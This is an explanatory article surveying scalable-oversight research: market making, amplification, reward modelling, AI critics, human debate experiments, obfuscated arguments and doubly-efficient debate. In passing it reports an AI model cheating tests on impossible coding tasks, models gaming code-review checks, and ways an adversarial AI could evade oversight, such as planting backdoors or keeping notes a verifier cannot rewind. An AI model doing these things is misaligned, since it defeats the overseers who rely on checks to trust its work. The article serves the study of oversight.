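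Market making also needs Adv to be short-sighted. If Adv plans ahead, it can earn more by releasing information in small pieces. In a commenter's example, H wants to know how many coins in a huge collection landed heads, and counts each hidden coin as half a head. Each coin that Adv reveals moves H's estimate by half a head, so Adv earns something every time. If M gave the true total at once, Adv would earn nothing. The commenter therefore doubted that training would settle on the truth, even with unlimited data. Hubinger replied that an Adv that considers how its habits affect M's predictions is not short-sighted in the required sense, but conceded that nobody knew whether training could enforce short-sightedness.

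Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making to other kinds of question and describe a related failure. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, a seller's claim raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, and further context would lower it to 20%. If the buyer pays right after reading the information, the seller earns twice as much under the paper's scoring rule by leaving out the context. In the market they propose, buyers can first buy information about the information on offer. The paper describes its method for training AI systems as still imperfect.

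Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with existing models, without training them. One copy of a model estimated the probability that an answer was right, and another copy argued to shift the estimate, for up to ten rounds. Across five sets of questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 models were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate at the end than at the start. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the change ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 points, and OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets. Since neither copy learned from rewards, the experiment didn't test the incentives the theory depends on. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from thinking for longer, because the comparison was between final and first answers.

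### The objection that equilibria are unreachable

One commenter on the catalogue argued that a high rank could be a drawback. At equilibrium, these proposals would produce models that solve problems outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does that. The safety arguments apply to models at equilibrium, so they don't establish that the models developers can actually train are safe. For debate, the objection assumes that P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved. For the proposals at EXP and above, it needs no such assumption, because theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P.

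Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that P was never meant literally. If people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing else, no machine could solve a problem that people can't. Shah can solve a small logic puzzle even if the general problem is NP-complete, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. He saw the proofs as a sanity check. Real models won't be optimal, but a learning algorithm deserves more trust if it would provably succeed with unlimited data and computing power. He found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because nobody expects people to simulate Turing machines, but real debaters might well narrow down a disagreement as the debate theorem describes.

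Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies" that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. He accepted that arguments about equilibrium may not apply to real models, and concluded that developers need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. The catalogue contains no such guarantees, so he conceded most of the objection.

The ranking is an unreliable guide even to relative power. Three entries moved up a class within days because someone found a better proof. Adding pointers moves amplification from EXP to R but doesn't make it easier to train a model or split a question.

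Later theorists have mostly used complexity theory to improve debate rather than to compare it with other proposals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. A 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*, links to Hubinger's catalogue but is about whether theorems about debate still hold when the judge is a black box. Market making, despite its high rank, attracted little follow-up on the Alignment Forum, where much of this work appears. In March 2025, the forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* was still a stub that listed three posts.

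### Splitting real questions

Amplification is useful only if people or models can split real questions into smaller ones, whatever complexity class it reaches in theory. The research organisation Ought set out to test this under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people worked together, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions, each person saw a small piece of the problem and had about 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

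In another experiment, participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person had ten minutes before handing their notes to the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from splitting up the work.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that in March 2019 the organisation switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of experts' work. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make claims about them, some true and some false. The experts backed each claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

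Judges who saw the bare claim did no better than chance. With full arguments and the most favourable scoring settings, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 55% to 67% under three other settings. Ought chose the most favourable settings after seeing the data, and the judges disagreed widely about individual steps.

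Many of the errors occurred when the relevant evidence didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which sounded like teenagers. Other details showed that they were adults, such as a character having graduated from college, but no single short quotation made this clear.

OpenAI tried splitting on a larger scale with books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues cut each book into passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise them. The model then summarised the combined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model on individual steps by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the whole book; doing so would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times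 as expensive. Three rounds of summarising summaries were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

About 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human-written one. Most summaries included important events but often left out major details or missed the broader context. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with the 2008 election victory, while the best human one starts with Obama's youth in Hawaii. A detail that seems minor in one passage may matter 200 pages later, but if the first summary omits it, it can't be used in the higher-level summaries.

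Wu and colleagues showed that people can supervise work on a text they haven't read. They didn't test whether people or models can find good ways to split a question, because a fixed program divided the books. EleutherAI, an open research group, used decomposition to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic tasks it couldn't otherwise do, but there was already a known way to split arithmetic problems, as there was for the five puzzles of 2018.

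## The claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one

Splitting a task is one way to make it easier to supervise. Another is to have the supervisor judge a whole result they could not have produced. Alignment researchers often defend the second approach with the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation", and cite P ≠ NP in support.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI systems on the scores of a reward model, which learns to predict a user's ratings. The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour.

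Some outcomes are hard to evaluate too. To rate an AI-written novel, the user would have to read all of it. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot and checking the grammar, then uses their reports to rate the novel. The assistants may need assistants of their own. In the notation of the debate theorem, the AI novelist supplies *x*, the assistant supplies *y*, and each further level adds a quantifier. If the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, training can push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues also left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

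They noted that their assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" or "no" can take as much work as answering the question. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

### Three claims in one slogan

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example that helps to pull the slogan apart. Someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" gets through. The slogan could mean any of three things about this function:

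- Checking a supplied proof is cheap. This is the definition of NP. If someone claims that the function is unsafe and names a path that gets through, a reviewer can run the function on that path and see.
- Finding a flaw is cheap. NP doesn't imply this. The function is safe only if no path gets through, which is a "for all" statement, and a reviewer has to search for the exception. If P ≠ NP, that search can be hard, so here the conjecture counts against the slogan.
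- People recognise a flaw once someone shows it to them. This is a claim about people, and no theorem covers it.

With AI critics, people don't have to rely on the claim that flaws are easy to find. A model searches for flaws, and a person only judges the ones it reports. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that checking whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. In complexity terms, this is the two-statement debate from the 2018 table, where the person judges whether an answer survives every critique.

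Leike later made the slogan part of OpenAI's alignment plan. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed building an AI system to do alignment research while people focus on evaluating its work. One of his arguments is that a paper submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they overlook the same things.

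Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If running suspicious code is too dangerous, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

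### Critics for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers then listed as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, deliberately planting a hard-to-spot flaw in some of them.

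Labellers given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone, and found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27%. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly invalid. Still, even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws on a task that takes a person ten minutes at most.

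Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model by the quality of the answers each one yields:

| Ability | Measure |
|---|---|
| Generating | Average quality of a single answer |
| Discriminating | Quality of whichever of two answers the model rates less likely to be flawed |
| Critiquing | Quality of whichever of two answers gets the less severe critique, as judged by a person |

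Using the model's own ratings or critiques to choose between two answers usually beat taking a single answer, and for summaries this advantage may have grown slightly with model size. Ratings worked better than critiques for summaries, by about the same margin at every size. Ratings also did better on 3-SAT puzzles, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, whose flaws were harder to find. But their ability to write critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. This matters for oversight because a person can't confirm a flaw that nobody has described. Saunders and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because a model can recognise the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries, and mark the answer down without detecting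 any particular flaw. Leike found the gap surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink as models got larger.

### Critics for code, and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained a GPT-4-based critic, CriticGPT, to review code. To know where the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about fifty minutes reviewing each example.

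Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor performance mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could outperform the models.

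The models also reported far more bugs that didn't exist. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and reported more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, the results were about as comprehensive as the originals and contained fewer false bugs, but still more than contractors produced alone. People can therefore filter out some false alarms but not all. The raters who scored the reviews also had a description of the known bug, which a supervisor normally wouldn't have.

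In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Most of the tasks didn't involve code, so the critic was useful outside its training. But most of its complaints didn't substantially lower the rating.

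McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and didn't study bugs spread over many lines. They also didn't check whether training on the assisted ratings produces a better coding model, which is the purpose of the method.

OpenAI has since put AI code review into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) describes a reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, but this doesn't measure how many bugs it missed. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

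### The gap in current models

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes the computational gap between producing an answer and checking it, which comes from P versus NP, from the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and this gap usually closed with further training. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct.

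GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. For obscure events they could neither state nor confirm the answer, for better-covered ones they could only confirm it, and for the best-covered ones they could do both. Share prices reached the last stage earlier than basketball scores, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. The gap between confirming an answer and stating it depends here on how much a model has read about the subject, not on P ≠ NP.

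Oversight depends more on whether a weak checker can judge a strong producer's answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. In favor of weak checkers, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were only about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs, though up to 25% less consistent with themselves. However, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the strongest models' errors are the hardest to detect. Checking helped most with answers from weak or middling models, whereas supervisors most need help with strong ones.

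Someone also has to supply the standard for the check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models are better at judging an answer against a given standard than at writing out everything the standard should accept. It also cites the opposite result for software tests, where models were better at writing checks than at telling which existing checks were correct. In later experiments with model judges, the gap between checking and producing answers, even where it existed, didn't predict when debate helped.

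### When checking is as hard as doing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the claim that checking is easier than producing as a basis for handing work to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid, but didn't know to look for when buying. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research done by AI to have similar flaws and still look good to people who don't know what to check.

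The discussion below the post extends this argument with two examples. Suppose 100 people each build one part of a product, it fails at launch, and any single part could have caused the failure. The person who made one connector may be unable to tell whether it worked, even in hindsight. Or suppose someone wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values. They couldn't check a proof that a particular fridge is best, because they can't tell whether the proof describes their values correctly. One commenter objects that this isn't a hard computational problem, because nobody has defined it as a computational problem. The objection is fair, but the buyer still can't check the proof, and P ≠ NP becomes irrelevant to the choice.

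Long-term effects raise a similar difficulty. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan for climate change may require answering economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. Breaking the evaluation into parts then leads back to the original question.

Defenders of the slogan reply that it makes a comparison. A chair may have hidden defects, but noticing them is still easier than building a better chair. They add that a supervisor can refuse work that is hard to check. Multiplying two large primes is easy and confirming that the result has exactly two prime factors is hard, but the check becomes easy if the producer has to supply the factors. Researchers have used games between a prover and a verifier to try to train models to support their answers in this way. For security, defenders rely on critics, because a hole in a program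 may be hard to find but a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm.

This is a good reply for flaws that a critic finds, but a critic can report one bug after another without showing that none remain. Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check. His argument holds if even one property necessary for safety is hard to check, such as whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers. Defenders answer that developers can test for many forms of deception and change how they train models if they find any. The two sides then disagree about how likely a dangerous form is to go undetected, which complexity theory can't settle.

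### What automatic checking has achieved

The claim has held up best where a program does the checking. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* links the success of this kind of training to tasks being much easier to verify than to solve. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to check their own solutions did about as well on six mathematics benchmarks as models trained to solve the problems. The Lean-checked proofs among OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts show how far AI systems can now get on problems where a computer can check every step.

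This success supports the claim that checking a supplied proof takes little computation. It doesn't show that people recognise flaws, because no person judges the answers. Programs can also check too little. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

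Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, argue that alignment research includes tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, researchers must decide what they can infer from an honesty test about a model's behaviour after release. They must also combine many results whose errors may be related. Ten reassuring experiments add little if they all share one false assumption. Other sciences can often correct mistakes that reviewers miss, but in alignment research such a mistake could lead developers to release a dangerous system.

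Bowkis and colleagues still consider scalable oversight one of the two leading ways to train AI systems for these tasks. The other is to train them on tasks that people can judge and to predict how well the skill carries over. But they warn that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because neither has a good way to combine related evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that automated researchers reduced alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

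## The first debates between people and the problem of obfuscated arguments

OpenAI researchers began testing debate on people in the second half of 2019. People who knew physics played the AI systems, and laypeople played the supervisor. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, compare the supervisor's problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. If no rules could make human experts helpful under those conditions, it would probably also be hard to train an AI system with superhuman expertise to be helpful.

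### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team avoided questions whose answers none of the debaters could explain, such as one about the odd behaviour of slinkies, even though videos show what happens.

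The team first planned to collect many verdicts on debates from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They would compare these verdicts with the answers of workers who had seen no arguments and of workers who had read a single explanation, either right or wrong. This would have tested prediction 1, that two opposed debaters help more than one adviser. But the workers rushed, and debates still failed when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

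The team therefore dropped the comparison and aimed for debates in which judges picked the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and participants felt that dishonesty was a fundamental disadvantage. When debates fell short, the team looked for the reason and changed the rules. Later in the project, it accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which left judges who were attentive but still found the physics hard.

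This approach finds loopholes quickly but doesn't measure how often debate works. The write-ups describe what went wrong in individual debates but don't report how often each side won. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the work with Paul Christiano, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it.

### Closing the loopholes

At first the debaters could write anything they liked in messages of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest debater could usually avoid giving a definite answer. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand, then asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

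The team then gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objects to the other's argument. Each later round is about one disputed objection from the round before, until the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Both debaters write at the same time, and both have to make their own case as well as attack the other's. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could frame the problem in a misleading way and leave the honest one attacking claims that were individually true.

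Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list further tactics and the rules that the team added in response:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Switching between two meanings of a word | Debaters can question a saved copy of the opponent |
| Reopening the same question to avoid a verdict | Choosing the next dispute costs a few points |
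| Exaggerating certainty | The scoring penalises confident mistakes |

The points penalty for choosing a dispute favours a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is, because that debater can recover the points by winning the debate. A debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

The change in scoring matters because many honest answers are probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one in each of those 98 cases but 5.3 points less in each of the other two, and so does worse overall.

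### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the opponent disputed that the displacement increases, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent disputed that the tub overflows, the dishonest side used it to mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement would have to increase for the water to spill. Each statement sounded reasonable in its own round, and the opponent had little room to explain the switch in 250 characters.

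Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been far too long. Cross-examination has a similar effect without the list. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" included the air. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer would help its side. If it consistently gives one meaning, an honest opponent attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

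Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can replay the debate from the original statement with that answer fixed. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

In theory, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The tiled floor from the first section shows why. Alice claims that the tiles can cover the floor with all their edges matching, but her plan is far too large to show the judge. Bob asks one saved copy of Alice which tile goes in a certain position, and another copy which tile goes next to it. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so Alice's best strategy is to settle on a complete plan beforehand. If no valid plan exists, her plan must contain two neighbouring tiles that clash, and Bob can find them because he has unlimited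 computing power. The judge only has to compare those two tiles. If a valid plan exists, Alice uses it and Bob finds no clash.

Barnes and colleagues sketch the same idea for a long computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. Without cross-examination, Alice can describe the halfway state vaguely and decide what she meant after Bob picks a half. Cross-examination prevents this by making her answer questions about single bits before she knows how the debate will proceed.

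The saved copies work like the two non-communicating provers that Babai, Fortnow and Lund used to extend interactive proofs to NEXP. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the same device without an opponent, restoring a single AI system to an earlier state before each question. They warn that the guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

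Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination could make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but are hard for the opponent, who is also a copy, to predict. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move and cannot privately agree on one. They thought the game might have no equilibrium.

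### A thousand plausible steps

Cross-examination can force Alice to commit to an argument, but Bob still has to find the mistake in it. The team ran into this problem with a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes, playing both sides, believed that without friction both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

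An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the error. By the end of 2020 the team had concluded that a dishonest debater can often create one on purpose.

Suppose Alice and Bob have both studied thousands of dams and can tell that a proposed one would fail. Alice argues that it would hold, and presents a calculation with 1,000 steps. All of them look plausible and 999 are correct, but neither debater knows which one is wrong. The judge, who can't follow the whole calculation, asks Bob to name a faulty step. Bob has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If he guesses wrong, the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half and asking Bob which half contains the error doesn't help, since he would have to guess right all ten times.

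Now suppose the dam would hold and all 1,000 steps are correct. A dishonest Bob can still insist that there is a mistake somewhere that he can't find. The judge checks a step and finds nothing wrong, which is also what happens 999 times in 1,000 when Alice is lying. Accepting long arguments that nobody can fault lets false ones through, but rejecting them throws out true ones as well. If there is one error, the judge has to check 500 steps at random for an even chance of finding it. A judge with time to check all 1,000 wouldn't need the debate.

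Alice can construct an argument like this without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe based on formal logic. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- The ground under the dam is more than half clay.
- If the ground is more than half clay, the dam will hold.

Together these claims imply that the dam will hold. It won't, so one of them must be false. The second is false if the ground is mostly clay. Otherwise only the first is false, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Alice then supports each claim with two more, built in a similar way around a new uncertain statement. The number of new claims doubles each round, reaching 1,024 in the tenth, but exactly one of them is false.

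Outside formal logic, the claims in an obfuscated argument also have to sound like ones an honest debater would make. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could write such claims for every physics question they were studying. A judge couldn't simply distrust long arguments, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters' final disagreements in these two arguments could also be tiny, with one side certain of a claim and the other giving it a probability of at least 96%, so the judge often had to be 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

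A simpler example from the same post uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because Bob may be able to convince the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They worry more about subjects where the difference between an honest argument and a dishonest one is harder to explain.

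### Where the PSPACE proof breaks

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always disputed the half of the range with the wrong count. The theorem guarantees this because it assumes optimal play, and an optimal player knows whether each subclaim is true, however long it would take to work out. An obfuscated argument also has an error in at least one half, but a debater with limited computing power may not know which half.

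Barnes and colleagues show how Alice could exploit this when counting. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a large range and can count short ranges exactly, but can only estimate the counts for ranges of intermediate length. Alice adds 8 to the true total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Bob can't tell that either count is wrong, so he picks a half at random. The expected excess falls to 4, then 2, then 1, and keeps halving. By the time the range is short enough for Bob to count, Alice's count is probably correct.

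Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is roughly NP with a verifier who can toss coins, so the prover has to supply a complete proof of manageable length. A commenter suggested that each debater write out the whole argument first and let the other quote from it. Barnes agreed that this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down. The original hope was that debaters could handle arguments far too long for that.

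*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows how much work this can add. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in 1,000 steps, but a person can check each step only if the system breaks it into 1,000 smaller ones. If Bob knows which large step is wrong, the debaters write out the 1,000 large steps and the 1,000 small ones behind the wrong step. If he doesn't, he may have to check the small steps behind every large one, a million in all, so splitting the problem saves no work.

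### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification depends on how someone splits the question, not on an opponent finding the flaw. When a commenter asked how the problem affects amplification, Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. In the dam example, the person H might ask X, the model, whether the ground is mostly clay and what would follow if it were. X guesses, and H combines the guesses into a wrong answer. Another split might lead to the right answer through questions X can answer. H can't always tell which split is which without working through the whole tree, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

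### Is it still harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Prediction 2 holds in the theorem because Bob can locate any false subclaim. An obfuscated argument, however, is easier to make than to refute, because Alice needs only a supply of uncertain statements, while Bob may have to search every branch. The prediction can still hold for arguments short enough to check in full. It can also hold for robust arguments, which reach a wrong conclusion only if they contain many errors, because a random check is then likely to find one. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

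The evidence that people or models can produce obfuscated arguments at will is weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. Its members had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at writing them with practice. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically.

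The same commenter proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes considered this the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument is needlessly complicated, for example because it tracks forces where an energy calculation would be simpler. But that sense comes from having solved many problems, and it is hard to justify to a lay judge in small steps.

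AI systems learn much of what they know in this way. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could tell the judge how well the rule did on each half of the training data and let the opponent dispute one half. But Barnes pointed out that neither debater would remember the results in that detail. Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, and that getting a model to reveal everything it knows would also require another method.

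Five years after the first write-up, the problem was still open, and researchers were listing its absence as an assumption. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. The developer would need, among other things, a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments give no advantage. They write that under the older rules, a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw. They hope to solve this with a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, which has conditions of its own. It also drops counterarguments, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked for a version that restores them, along with cross-examination. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) count obfuscated arguments among the limitations of debate and look for protocols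 with a single prover.

Later experiments have done little to settle how common the problem is. Geoffrey Irving wrote that they had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers had therefore paid too little attention to its details. Debate can raise judges' average accuracy in an experiment even if an obfuscated argument would win every time, as long as none of the debaters thinks of using one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate itself, but without building any hidden flaws into the arguments. Irving wants datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments and more debates between people. He also praised Barnes's experiments for using reliability as the standard for debate, whereas some later studies tested only whether it beat a baseline.

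## Debate theorems for debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step in an opponent's argument. Obfuscated arguments work because real debaters often can't find it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to design debates that an honest debater can win with limited computing power. They point out that theorists who assume unlimited debaters may approve rules under which an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution.

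### Writing out the whole argument

The paper's example is a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but a developer can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats the lawyers' judgement as an oracle. A debater queries the oracle by predicting what a person would say, while the judge queries it by asking a real person, so only the judge's queries take human time. The debaters can use their predictions however they like, including to mislead.

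A debate protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less. Ideally, the judge asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the task is. Prediction 2, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, holds for the problems such a protocol covers.

Suppose checking a contract takes *T* steps, some of which need human judgement, such as deciding whether clause 14 contradicts clause 9. The simplest protocol has three steps.

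1. Alice writes out the result of every step, ending with the verdict that the contract is sound.
2. Bob repeats the calculation and names one step where Alice's result doesn't follow from the earlier results it uses.
3. The judge reads only that step and those earlier results, and asks a person if the step needs human judgement.

If the contract is sound and Alice is honest, every step is right, so she wins whichever step Bob points to. If it isn't sound, at least one of her steps is wrong, because a calculation without a wrong step would have reached the right verdict. Bob can find the wrong step by doing the calculation once. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because it doesn't change which steps are correct.

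The theorem covers any problem that an algorithm can solve in *T* steps with access to human judgement. Each honest debater needs time proportional to at most *T* log *T*. The judge asks a person at most one question and, if such questions are *l* bits long, needs time proportional to at most *l* log *T*. The same protocol works when Alice has to find the solution herself. She supplies the solution and an argument for it, and the two sides debate whether the argument passes every check.

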